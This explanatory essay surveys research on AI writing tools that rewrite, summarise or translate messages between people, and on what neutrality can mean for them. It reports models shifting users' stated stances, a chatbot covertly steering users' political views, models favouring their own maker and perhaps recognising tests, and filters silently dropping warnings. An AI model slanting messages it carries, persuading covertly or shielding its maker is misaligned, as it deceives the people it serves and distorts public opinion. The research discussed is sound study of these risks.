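Random errors mostly cancel out in an average. If a careless tool moved half of all posts up by 0.1 and the other half down by 0.1, it would misrepresent every writer but barely change the average opinion on the platform. When the errors are independent, the error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of posts, so with 10,000 posts it would be only about 0.001. A tool that adds 0.08 to every post misrepresents each writer less, but the average stays 0.08 too high however many people post. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, the students' revisions moved in different directions, while the models' revisions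 mostly moved in the same one.

### Rewrites that lean one way

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested their nine models on 13 contested topics, from gun control to school uniforms. The models had to turn people's arguments into social media posts, or improve posts from Twitter, without changing the meaning. Software scored each text's stance by comparing it with texts that people had labelled as for or against. The sample contained equal numbers of posts from each side, so a model that only made everyone sound more certain would have pushed the two groups apart and left the average stance about where it was.

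Google's Gemma 3 12B still shifted the average post towards support on five of the six Twitter topics, including feminism and abortion, and against the sixth, atheism. Models from different companies had largely similar biases, so a platform couldn't rely on switching supplier to fix the problem.

These results exclude rewrites that changed sides, which the researchers counted separately because a user would be unlikely to post them. The table gives the share of posts that changed sides for Gemma and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study.

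| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against to for / for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for / for to against |
|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% / 0.4% | 18.8% / 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% / 6.4% | 14.9% / 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% / 0.2% | 20.8% / 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% / 21.8% | 1.6% / 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% / 19.3% | 3.6% / 1.5% |

Some reversals came from missed sarcasm. One writer mocked alarm about melting ice and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, and a model returned a sincere call for climate action.

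The scoring software probably caused others. It misjudged about 18% of the human posts on feminism, and it may score upbeat wording as support. Language models often write upbeat text, and on most of these topics the upbeat side is the one in favour. Even atheism fits this pattern, since people who post against it tend to write warmly about faith. Part of the measured bias could therefore be a change of tone, and finding out how much would require human readers. But the scores also reflect political content. When the researchers told Gemma to support conservative views, its shift in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed.

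Tsirtsis and colleagues also had models write their own statements on each topic. The stance of those statements predicted the bias in the edits only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41, which accounts for about a sixth of the variation. On atheism, the models' own statements were favourable, but their edits leaned against it. A company that tested only a model's stated opinions would miss much of the bias in how it edits other people's writing.

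A rewrite can also make people on both sides seem more extreme. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions, with and without AI. Readers who didn't know about the AI judged the assisted writers to be about 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. Shifts like that could cancel out in the average, but supporters and opponents of the rent cap would each think the other side more extreme than it is.

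Writers did little to correct the AI's paragraphs. They edited only 23% of them, and a warning that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on how often they did so. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration. In a later experiment, software chose the draft closest to the writer's stance from several options. That cut the exaggeration by about half, but writers then preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 49% of cases, down from 59%. A company that wants people to use its tool therefore has little reason to make this correction.

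### How a small shift could grow

What happens when people form their views partly by reading one another's rewritten posts? Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of opinion change, named after the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen. It proceeds in rounds:

1. Everyone begins with an initial opinion between 0 and 1.
2. Everyone posts their current opinion, and the AI alters it on the way to the readers.
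3. Each person averages the altered opinions of the people they follow, giving some of them more weight than others.
4. Each person's new opinion is a mixture of that average and their own initial opinion, and the next round begins.

In symbols, person *i*'s opinion in the next round is

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *λ* *x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − *λ*) Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ(*t*)).

Here *λ* is stubbornness, the weight people keep on their initial opinion. *W*ᵢⱼ is the share of attention that person *i* gives person *j*, and *f* is the change the AI makes. In the simplest version,

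*f*(*x*) = *m* *x* + (1 − *m*) *ν*,

where *ν* is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves alone. The slope *m* is the fraction of the distance from that point that survives the edit.

Suppose stubbornness is 0.3, the slope is 0.8, the neutral point is 0.8 and the city's average opinion of the rent cap is 0.4, so people lean against it. The AI turns an opinion of 0.4 into 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48, a one-off bias of 0.08. After the first round, the average opinion is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.48 = 0.456. In the second round, the AI edits posts that already reflect the first shift, and the average rises to 0.487. After the third round it is 0.505, just past the midpoint.

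The long-run shift is the one-off bias multiplied by

(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)) = 0.7 / 0.44 ≈ 1.59,

which gives about 0.127 and a final average of 0.527. The average stops there because two forces balance. The AI's edits still push it up by 0.038 per round, and people's attachment to their initial views pulls it down by the same amount. Without the AI it would have stayed at 0.4. If opinions are spread evenly around the average, a majority against the cap has become a slight majority in favour, although nobody has made a new argument.

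### How far to trust the model

The formula assumes that the AI edits every post in the same way, that everyone is equally stubborn and that no one has more influence overall than anyone else. It also assumes that people keep following the same accounts and take the edited posts at face value.

Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in simulations. They used a real Twitter network of about 81,000 accounts, let stubbornness vary between users and replaced the straight line with the shifts they had measured for Gemma. In simulations about abortion, with 60% of users relying on the AI, the largest long-run shift across many imagined populations was 8.9 times the one-off bias. The simple formula gives a factor that high only if stubbornness is about 0.1 or lower, meaning that people give at least nine-tenths of the weight to what others post.

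Most people don't seem to be that impressionable. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues, 2016), 861 people estimated colour proportions or counted objects in pictures, then revised their answers after seeing other people's. Most gave the group's answers less than half the weight. If stubbornness in the rent-cap example were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the long-run shift would fall to 0.047 and the city would still lean against the cap. With a slope of 0.8, the network amplifies the AI's bias when stubbornness is below about 0.44 and dampens it above that. People may also hold political views more firmly than guesses about a picture. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, participants in group discussions could leave people they disagreed with, which the model doesn't allow.

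But the estimation experiment measured the weight people kept on their current answer, whereas stubbornness in the Friedkin–Johnsen model is the weight they always keep on their first answer. If people gradually forget their first answer, even a small weight on others' posts would eventually move the average to the AI's neutral point of 0.8.

*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) reports that experiments have supported the original Friedkin–Johnsen model for small and medium-sized groups. Applying the model to a platform with millions of users and an AI between them is a much larger step. The findings of Röttger and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with a slope below 1, because an AI with that slope brings the two sides closer together, while the writers in their study came across as more extreme. The worked example is therefore best read as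 showing how a small bias could grow, and under which conditions, rather than predicting how much it will grow.

### One line in X's instructions

Nobody had asked the models in these editing experiments to favour a side. The "Explain this post" button on X is a clearer case of a platform's choices affecting the result, because a single guideline tilted Grok's explanations.

To measure the tilt, Tsirtsis and colleagues chose 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. They sent each post to Grok five times with the instructions X had published. Grok returned three short claims each time, 1,170 in total, and GPT-5.4 classified each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half of the claims supported the post and 4% opposed it.

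The researchers defined support bias as

*P*(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − *P*(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post),

where each *P* is the probability of getting that kind of claim for that kind of post. A value of 0 would mean equal support for both sides. They estimated it at 0.24, with a plausible range from 0.09 to 0.38.

The researchers removed the four content guidelines in X's instructions one at a time. Only one made a difference, an instruction to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for being unafraid of unpopular opinions.) Including it raised the support bias by 0.20, and without it the bias was not statistically significant. The guideline doesn't mention abortion or a political side, so an employee reviewing the text might not have predicted its effect.

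The audit covered one topic and used posts from 2016. It queried Grok through the developer interface, so what users saw on X may have differed somewhat. It measured the context Grok supplied and didn't test whether that context changed anyone's mind. Gemma's edits had moved posts on the same topic in the opposite direction, towards support for abortion, so the direction of a bias on one topic can depend on the system, the task and the instructions.

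### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In the opinion model, the AI changes what other people read but not what the writer thinks. Experiments with deliberately biased assistants suggest that writers' views change too.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others got suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media was good for society or that it was bad. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

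Few participants noticed the slant. Even when the suggestions contradicted their own views, only 30% called them unbalanced. But GPT-3 tended to follow a writer who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers strengthened the push by repeating the hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An assistant with an accidental bias would probably give way to the writer more often. Participants also took the survey within minutes of writing, so the results can't show whether their new opinions lasted.

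More recent experiments found a similar effect on other issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that more than 2,500 people took part, and that those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. They included people who accepted none of the suggestions.

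Suggestions could change what a writer thinks about even when she rejects them. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), which analysed about 1,290 writing sessions, an assistant favourable to social media mostly suggested topics such as global connections, while a critical one suggested addiction and bullying. If the tenant deletes a suggestion that landlords will sell up under a rent cap, she might still end up answering that argument.

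### Eight weeks of covert argument

These participants had to write about an issue the researchers had chosen, with biased suggestions on the screen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden influence in more ordinary use. They built a general chatbot, recruited registered voters in three US states and gave them four weeks to get used to it, then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

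The eight weeks moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The margin of error ran from −1.6 to 3.7, so this can't be distinguished from no effect. A finer measure, based on three questions, showed a small effect that was just statistically significant. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

Lack of opportunity was part of the reason. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to give it more chances. But the people it did reach also changed their views little, perhaps because a passing mention is weaker than a sustained argument. The covert remarks came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. The attempt also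 had a downside for the provider, since users found the covert chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

We can compare these results with the opinion model by converting them to its scale from 0 to 1.

| Source | What people experienced | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Science News | Biased suggestions while writing an essay | about 0.12 |
| Röttger and colleagues | Reading an AI-assisted paragraph instead of the writer's own | 0.014 |
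| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot | 0.012 |
| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive conversation | 0.12 |

The long-run shift of 0.127 in the rent-cap example is therefore about as large as the effect of arguing openly with every resident, which seems a lot to expect from edited posts. The second row is closest to the situation in the model, and the extra persuasion there came from the paragraphs that AI had distorted most. But readers on a platform see many posts, and nobody knows how far such small effects add up.

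An intermediary also has an advantage over the covert chatbot because it doesn't have to steer anyone towards the subject. A tenant who presses "improve" on a post about rents has already raised it, and her readers have chosen to read about it. Velez and colleagues found some evidence that this matters. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to present it favourably. These conversations moved opinions about five times as much as the eight weeks of covert argument, and a smaller effect remained three weeks later.

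Readers may also find the bias harder to notice. People who used the covert chatbot got its arguments from one source and could become suspicious of it. On the neighbourhood platform, the same slant would appear in posts that dozens of neighbours made under their own names. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on a real platform, which could track readers' opinions as well as writers'.

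## What neutrality can mean for an intermediary

Suppose the tenant's platform responds to complaints about slanted rewrites by promising that its writing tool is neutral. The tenant may then expect her messages to arrive as she meant them, and her landlord may expect the tool not to help her against him, but the company could meet either expectation without meeting the other.

### Four standards

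At least four different standards go by the name of neutrality.

| Standard | The tool meets it if | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The recipient gets what the sender meant, at every level from facts to tone | "By Friday" becomes "soon" |
| Symmetry | Swapping the two people would swap their treatment too | The tool softens tenants' threats and leaves landlords' alone |
| Balanced effect | Neither side gains at the other's expense, compared with talking directly | The landlord saves a call-out fee and the tenant has two more cold nights |
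| Independence | The output stays the same when only the deployer's stake changes | Threats to withhold rent disappear once the platform earns a share of it |

Three of these can be written as formulas. Where *x* is an opinion between 0 and 1 and *g*(*x*) is the rewritten opinion, a symmetric tool satisfies

*g*(1 − *x*) = 1 − *g*(*x*),

so it moves someone who is strongly against a proposal exactly as far as someone who is strongly in favour, in the opposite direction. Balanced effect applies the earlier outcome test to both people at once. If *D*₁ and *D*₂ are their average gains over talking directly, the tool fails when one is positive and the other negative. Independence is what the stake test checks: *g*(*x*, *s*) must equal *g*(*x*, *s*′) for any two stakes *s* and *s*′ that the deployer might have.

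Balanced effect is a fairly lenient standard because, like the right to refuse a revised deal, it allows one side to gain more than the other. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) adopts a stricter standard used by the philosopher Joseph Raz, under which you are neutral between two rivals only if you help or hinder both equally.

Philosophers developed these distinctions for governments. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten (2012) distinguishes a state's intentions, the policy it adopts and the policy's effects. Most earlier writers looked for neutrality in the intentions or the effects, but Patten looks for it in the policy itself and calls this neutrality of treatment. Symmetry is the equivalent for an intermediary. Independence is close to neutrality of intentions, but it is easier to check because it doesn't require knowing the company's intentions. Fidelity has no counterpart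 in Patten's scheme, since governments don't usually carry messages between citizens.

### How the standards conflict

A tool that passed on every message unchanged would meet all four standards if the two people understood each other perfectly. The standards begin to conflict when the tool changes something, or when the two people would have misunderstood each other without it.

Suppose the tenant writes in Spanish that her landlord is a liar, and the software translates the insult exactly. Hale and Gratch cite an analysis of online disputes, which found that people were less likely to settle when one had expressed negative emotion in a way that attacked the other's dignity. The exact translation may end the negotiation. A milder one might get the boiler fixed and the rent paid, which would leave both people better off and meet the standard of balanced effect. But the landlord would not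 know that she had called him a liar.

Conveying a message faithfully can also help one side at the other's expense. Suppose Ruth, whose first language isn't English, writes to her landlord, "Maybe it is possible the plumber comes Friday?" and means that the plumber must come then. Reading this unaided, the landlord would take it as a wish and wait for a cheaper appointment. A tool that conveys what she meant gets her a plumber on Friday and costs him a call-out fee. This leaves her better off and him worse off than direct conversation would, but few people would blame the tool for that. Direct conversation is a poor measure of fairness when one side has been profiting from a misunderstanding.

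A symmetric rule can affect two people unequally when only one of them has a grievance. Suppose a tool scores how forceful each message is from 0 to 1 and moves every score 40% of the way to 0.5. A tenant who has had no heating for nine days writes a message that scores 0.9, and the tool lowers it to 0.74. Her landlord, who has nothing to complain about, writes one that scores 0.6, and the tool lowers it to 0.56. The rule is symmetric because it would have treated him the same way if he had been the angry one. But it lowers her score by 0.16 and his by only 0.04, which puts her at a disadvantage if forceful messages get boilers repaired.

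### A symmetric rule that moves the average

The same rule can change what a whole city appears to think about a rent cap. Let 0 mean strongly against the cap and 1 strongly in favour. The rule is

*g*(*x*) = *x* + 0.4(0.5 − *x*) = 0.6*x* + 0.2.

It turns a supporter's 0.9 into 0.74 and an opponent's 0.1 into 0.26. Both move 0.16 towards the middle, so neither person is treated worse than the other.

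Now suppose that 80% of residents hold 0.9 and 20% hold 0.1. Their average opinion is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

and the average of their rewritten posts is

0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644.

The average falls by 0.096 because four posts move down for every one that moves up. If the council adopts the cap only when average support reaches 0.7, the supporters lose the cap because of a rule that treated every post alike. In the opinion model of Tsirtsis and colleagues, with a stubbornness of 0.3, the average would fall further and settle at about 0.62.

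The platform could keep the average at 0.74 by pulling posts towards that value instead of 0.5. Supporters would then move from 0.9 to 0.836 and opponents from 0.1 to 0.356. But each opponent's post would move four times as far as each supporter's, so opponents could fairly say that the tool was rewriting their posts to suit the majority. With groups of these sizes, no rule that brings the two sides closer can move them equally far and also keep the average the same.

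*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes a similar conflict in the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that neutrality of procedure, aim and effect could not all hold at once. He thought neutrality of effect was impossible and not worth pursuing. The paper argues that such contradictions need not stop anyone from building responsible AI. That seems right for the rent-cap tool too, provided the platform tells residents whether it has chosen to protect equal treatment or the average.

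### Independence from the deployer

Independence is compatible with each of the other standards, because a company can choose whatever rule it thinks best and apply it regardless of who pays. It also guarantees the least, since a tool that favoured landlords for no commercial reason would still meet it.

Even so, models from several companies seem to fall short of it. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven AI companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and other models scored how favourable each answer was. After adjusting for how bad each story was and how favourable each model was in general, they estimated how much more favourably each company's models treated their own maker. A score of 0 means no difference, and 1 means that a model always defends its own company and always condemns the rest. The estimates were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08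 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. They found no evidence of favouritism in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

These differences are too small to notice in a single answer. Within the four companies, the newest models showed the least favouritism, although they may have been better at recognising a test. The experiment covered chatbot answers, so it can't show whether a model would soften a customer's complaint about its maker when asked to improve the wording.

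Finke and Casper can't tell why the favouritism arose. A company may have intended it or caused it by accident, for example by training on its employees' writing. A model might even have developed a goal of protecting its maker. A tenant who wants an independent tool doesn't need to know which explanation is right, since the standard concerns only the tool's output.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

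Some writers think that the search for a neutral tool is hopeless from the start. Applied to an intermediary, their argument runs:

1. Every rewrite selects what to keep, add and leave out.
2. Selecting requires a view of what matters.
3. Every such view favours someone.
4. So no rewrite is neutral.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) draws partly on Iwasa to defend a related conclusion about AI answers to political questions.

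Every rewrite selects what to keep and what to change, since a text that changed nothing would be a copy. A company could avoid selecting by refusing to rewrite disputed messages, but Fisher and colleagues argue that doing nothing favours the stronger side. Iwasa retells an example of this from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, in which two children each want their father's support in a quarrel. The older, stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally.

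Raz instead used the father's choice to show that neutrality differs from fairness, since by staying out the father is neutral but unfair to the younger child. By the same reasoning, a tool that passes on every message unchanged is neutral between a tenant who writes her own emails and a landlord whose lawyer writes his, but it does nothing to make the exchange fair. Human mediators face this choice too. In *Impartiality and Neutrality in Mediation*, Gaffney describes how mediators who support the weaker party risk their neutrality, and considers whether "multi-partial" describes the role more accurately.

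An intermediary also needs some view of what matters, but it doesn't have to be the company's. If the tenant marks her deadline as essential and the tool keeps it, the tool is using her view. A mediator can't always take its view from a participant like this. Hale and Gratch instructed their AI mediator to act "neutral", and also listed unreasonable demands as a reason to step in. Judging a demand unreasonable requires some opinion about what a seller owes a customer.

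Fisher and colleagues add that the idea of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so anyone who defends it has already taken a side. Patten has a good answer. The United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway because it wants to remain friends with Sweden. Its reason isn't neutral, yet it favours neither Denmark nor Norway. In the same way, a platform could treat tenants' and landlords' messages alike because it believes people should speak for themselves. Someone who thinks tenants should keep quiet will reject that belief, but the platform still treats both sets of messages alike.

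On this account, neutrality has limits because it serves other values. Patten thinks a state owes no neutrality to ways of life that deny other people the same freedom, and that more important considerations can outweigh its duty to be neutral. A tool mediating a dispute over rent could therefore block a death threat and still be neutral about the rent itself.

### Does every view favour someone?

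Most of the disagreement is about this premise. Iwasa supports it with an example in which one person wants −4 units of something and another wants 6, so a supply of 1 is equally far from both. If a third person wants exactly 1, no supply is equally far from all three. With thousands of people, there will almost never be a supply equally far from everyone.

This objection is weaker against a tool for private messages than against a government, because most messages involve two people, and a midpoint exists between two people. It applies better to a summary of a meeting with five speakers. But equal distance is a strange goal in either case. Iwasa points out that a supply of 1,000 would be close to neutral by this measure, although nobody wants it. A summary so vague that it misrepresented every speaker equally would also count as neutral.

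The premise also depends on what "favours" means. Patten imagines a town that opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Many residents want softball and only a handful want cricket, so the softball players get their games while the cricketers can never find enough people for a match. If a rule favours someone whenever its effects are unequal, nearly every rule does, including the protection of basic freedoms, and the word no longer separates biased rules from fair ones. If favouring means treating people unequally, the town has favoured neither group, because it gave both the same permission. The impossibility argument is therefore strong against a promise of equal effects and much weaker against a promise of symmetric treatment.

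Symmetry is also difficult to apply, because someone has to decide what counts as the same treatment. The rule "remove threats to withhold rent" applies to everyone but restricts only tenants, because only they pay rent. A proper swap would require finding the landlord's equivalent, which might be a threat to delay a repair or keep the deposit, and checking whether the tool removes that too. Patten accepts that his standard needs a measure of treatment that isn't simply a measure of results. He argues that such a measure exists in at least some cases, as when a philanthropist gives two projects equal sums and one achieves more with the money.

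Claims about effects need a starting point for comparison, and Raz doubted that there is a correct one. He considered Uruguay during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia, when it had no dealings with either country. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied something that only one of them lacked. If withholding help counts as harm, neutrality required Uruguay to start supplying it. But most people would say that doing so in the middle of the war would have broken its neutrality. The philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that the starting point is what each side could reasonably have expected. Iwasa objects that reasonable people can expect different things in the same situation.

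If two people would otherwise have emailed each other, their unassisted emails are a sensible baseline for judging the AI's effect. If they share no language, the baseline could be a dictionary, a bilingual cousin or no conversation at all, and the same translation could look helpful or harmful depending on which is chosen. The baseline may also change as people adopt AI. Once a landlord uses it for every message, a tenant without it is no longer in the same position as when neither used it.

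### Getting closer to neutral

Fisher and colleagues cite Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and argue that AI systems should approximate it. Iwasa reads the same book by Raz as an argument that a state can't even approximate neutrality between ideas of the good life. Both could be right, because we can measure how far a tool departs from neutrality once we have chosen a starting point, and Raz's doubts are about choosing that starting point.

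Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques for answering political questions. The table adapts these techniques to messages and combines the two that rely on transparency. The weaknesses it lists are based on those Fisher and colleagues identify.

| Technique | What an intermediary would do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to rewrite a disputed message | Gives no help; biased if it refuses only one side |
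| Avoidance | Correct the spelling and leave the argument alone | May frustrate a user who wanted more |
| Reasonable pluralism | Offer versions that reflect several reasonable views | More to read; someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Transparency | Show which way the rewrite leans | The slant still reaches the reader |
| Uniform neutrality | Give the same draft the same rewrite, whoever wrote it | Users have less control |
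| Reflective neutrality | Give each person a tool that shares their views | Neither tool is impartial |
| Diversity | Let people choose among tools with different leanings | Harder to understand; some tools may do harm |

No technique for staying neutral suits every request. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports that senior experts, interviewed about neutrality in US politics, settled on a flowchart that first sorts a question by type and then applies rules for that type. The best rating an answer can get is "approximate neutrality". The experts judged the question and answer together, and it makes sense to judge a rewritten message together with the request in the same way. Softening a tenant's complaint is fair if the tenant asked for a softer tone, but biased if the tenant only asked for a spelling check.

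Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested whether opposing sides can accept the same text. They define a neutral answer as one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides, among answers where no alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers to questions about 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. The raters didn't know which model had written an answer or what instructions the model had received.

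The most successful answers gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among people on the more liberal side. An answer written entirely from the reader's own side scored slightly higher, at about 0.75, and one from the opposing side scored less than 0.5. GPT's ordinary answers averaged 0.60 among conservatives and 0.72 among liberals.

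This is good evidence against the claim that every text must please one side more than the other, but the approval was lukewarm. Every issue had an answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, on a scale where 0.50 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing with the statement "I approve of this AI response" and 0.75 means agreeing. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer included both sides instead of only theirs. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because they thought there were not two sides to consider.

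Equal approval also differs from the four standards. Both sides might approve of a rewrite that harms one of them without either noticing, and both might dislike an accurate translation of an angry exchange. The participants were reading about public issues and had nothing of their own at stake, whereas a landlord reading a demand for repairs has a reason to disapprove of it however fairly the tool words it.

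### Would both sides accept the rule in advance?

If no standard can satisfy everyone, perhaps the two people could agree on a rule. *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a version of this idea in which a neutral state may not promote an idea of the good life unless the people under its authority consent. A weaker version requires only a consensus in society. The entry gives an objection to the weaker version, which is that a state could promote a religion with the firm support of most citizens and still not look neutral. Likewise, if most of a platform's users voted to soften every message, the tenant who wants hers left alone would not have consented.

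People who already know their position tend to choose rules that suit them. Rawls therefore imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place in society they would have. The tenant and landlord could likewise choose a rule for the tool before learning which of them would own the building. Both would probably want it to preserve dates and promises exactly, since either might need to rely on them. Neither would have an obvious reason to accept a rule that softened only tenants' threats.

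The veil doesn't settle every case. Suppose a rule gives a landlord 6 points and takes 4 from a tenant. Someone with an even chance of being either would gain 1 point on average, so someone willing to take the risk would accept the rule even though it helps the landlord and harms the tenant. Rawls thought that people choosing the basic rules of a society would protect themselves against the worst position, and someone who reasoned that way would refuse. Whether people accept a rule depends on how they feel about risk and how bad the worst position is. A rule that might leave a family without heating is harder to accept than one that might cost a buyer a small discount.

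It also matters whether people actually change places. On a second-hand marketplace, someone may buy a bicycle in May and sell one in June, so a rule that favours sellers will both help and hurt the same person. Most tenants on a rental platform will never be landlords there. Even if such a tenant would have accepted a rule that favours landlords from behind a veil of ignorance, she never actually agreed to it.

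### When only one side installed the tool

One person usually installs the tool, and the other may not know it exists. How much this matters depends on whose words the tool changes.

If the tenant uses the AI tool to rewrite her own messages, the landlord has no general right to refuse. She could have asked a friend for the same help, and nobody expects the friend to be neutral. He can still object if the tool makes her say something false or if its use hides something he needs to know, as he could with any misleading letter.

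A tool that changes the other person's words needs a better justification. In the co-parenting example, the mother installed a filter without the father's agreement. She could have refused to read his messages at all, so he can hardly insist that she read them in the tone he chose. But he has a reasonable interest in knowing whether a deadline or a legal warning reached her. A filter can soften abuse and still respect that interest if it passes on facts and commitments, but not if it removes the warning without telling either parent.

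The case for requiring both people's consent is strongest when the tool changes what each of them receives. A tenant whose landlord's platform rewrites all messages may have tapped "agree" on her first day, but that is weak consent if the app is the only way to report a broken boiler. The landlord's side installed the tool, which doesn't prove that it favours him, since it could still meet all four standards. But only his side can change its settings or remove it. To have a real choice, the tenant would need to be able to see the tool's rule in plain words, send a message unaltered and read the original of any message she receives. Those options would give her something like the right of refusal that made the AI's proposals safer in the experiment on improving deals.

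People's sense of being treated fairly is useful evidence of an intermediary's neutrality, but it isn't enough. Szejda and Ebesu Hubbard (2019), in *Neutrality and satisfaction in the mediation session*, surveyed the parties and mediators in 35 real sessions at community mediation centres. The parties overwhelmingly considered their mediators neutral, and the mediators rated their own neutrality even higher. Parties' judgments of neutrality depended more on whether the mediator seemed to treat both sides equally than on whether they explained what was happening. Yet how long each person spoke was not significantly related to how equal the treatment seemed. The sample was small, and the parties could watch how the mediator dealt with the other side, which a landlord and tenant can't do if each sees only the final text of an AI's rewrite.

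An openly partial tool may sometimes be better than one that claims to be neutral. *Is Mediator Neutrality Holding Us Back in Conflict Resolution* (Kluwer Mediation Blog, 2025) describes the scholar Linda Mulcahy's proposal that mediators should acknowledge their biases instead of pretending to have none. Stray and colleagues note that a mediator with close ties to a conflict can sometimes be effective. If the tenant knows that the landlord's assistant works for the landlord, she can read its messages as she would read a letter from his lawyer, and find help of her own.

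## Duties to one side or to both in professional codes, law and developers' rules

Interpreters, mediators and advocates have long had rules about what they owe each side. An interpreter owes both sides an accurate account of what the other said. A mediator owes both sides impartial help in reaching their own decision. An advocate is loyal to one side but owes the other honesty. When a landlord's lawyer writes to a tenant, the tenant knows that the lawyer works for the landlord.

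Suppose the tenant demands heating by Friday, then adds in Spanish, "I could manage until Sunday." Who hears that remark determines what happens to it.

In the United States, the National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators requires court interpreters to keep every element of a message, including hedges and repetitions, without adding or explaining anything. They must also stay impartial, ask when they haven't understood, and correct their own mistakes. If the tenant makes the remark while testifying, the interpreter must translate it, even though it weakens her case. The rules for health care interpreters are looser. The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care asks them to take the cultural context into account, and lets them speak up for a patient whose health or dignity is at risk.

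If she tells a mediator about Sunday in a private session, the mediator can't pass it on without her consent. The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which three American professional bodies adopted in 2005, define impartiality as freedom from favouritism, bias and prejudice. They also protect self-determination, meaning each party's free and informed choice. A mediator mustn't push the tenant towards Sunday to raise the settlement rate, and shouldn't accept a fee that depends on the result. A rental platform that mediated disputes while keeping a percentage of the rent would have the kind of stake this rule is meant to exclude.

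The tenant's own lawyer would not mention Sunday and would keep asking for Friday. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, the client decides whether to settle, and the lawyer protects her confidences. But the lawyer can't invent a doctor's letter about the cold, because the rules forbid false statements of material fact to anyone. A lawyer dealing with someone who has no lawyer also may not pretend to be neutral. That rule would suit AI tools, since a tenant who reads a message from "the building's assistant" may not realise that it works for her landlord.

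### Which role each tool resembles

| Tool | Closest human role | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reply suggester | Agent of the person replying | An agent would ask whether Thursday suits her before offering to accept it |
| Tone rewriter | Advocate who polishes a client's letter | An advocate knows the case and would object to losing the deadline |
| Meeting summariser | Interpreter, if everyone shares the notes | An interpreter may not leave anything out, and a summariser has to |
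| Translator | Interpreter | Software rarely asks what a speaker meant or goes back to correct itself |

A summariser that serves both sides is the hardest to match to a single professional role, because it needs an interpreter's accuracy in what it includes and a mediator's impartiality in choosing what to include. An inbox summary for the landlord alone works for him as an assistant would, so the tenant can't expect equal treatment from it.

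The same tone rewriter can also change roles. It works like the tenant's advocate when it polishes her own letter, but it is closer to a mediator that neither person chose if the platform applies it to every message in both directions.

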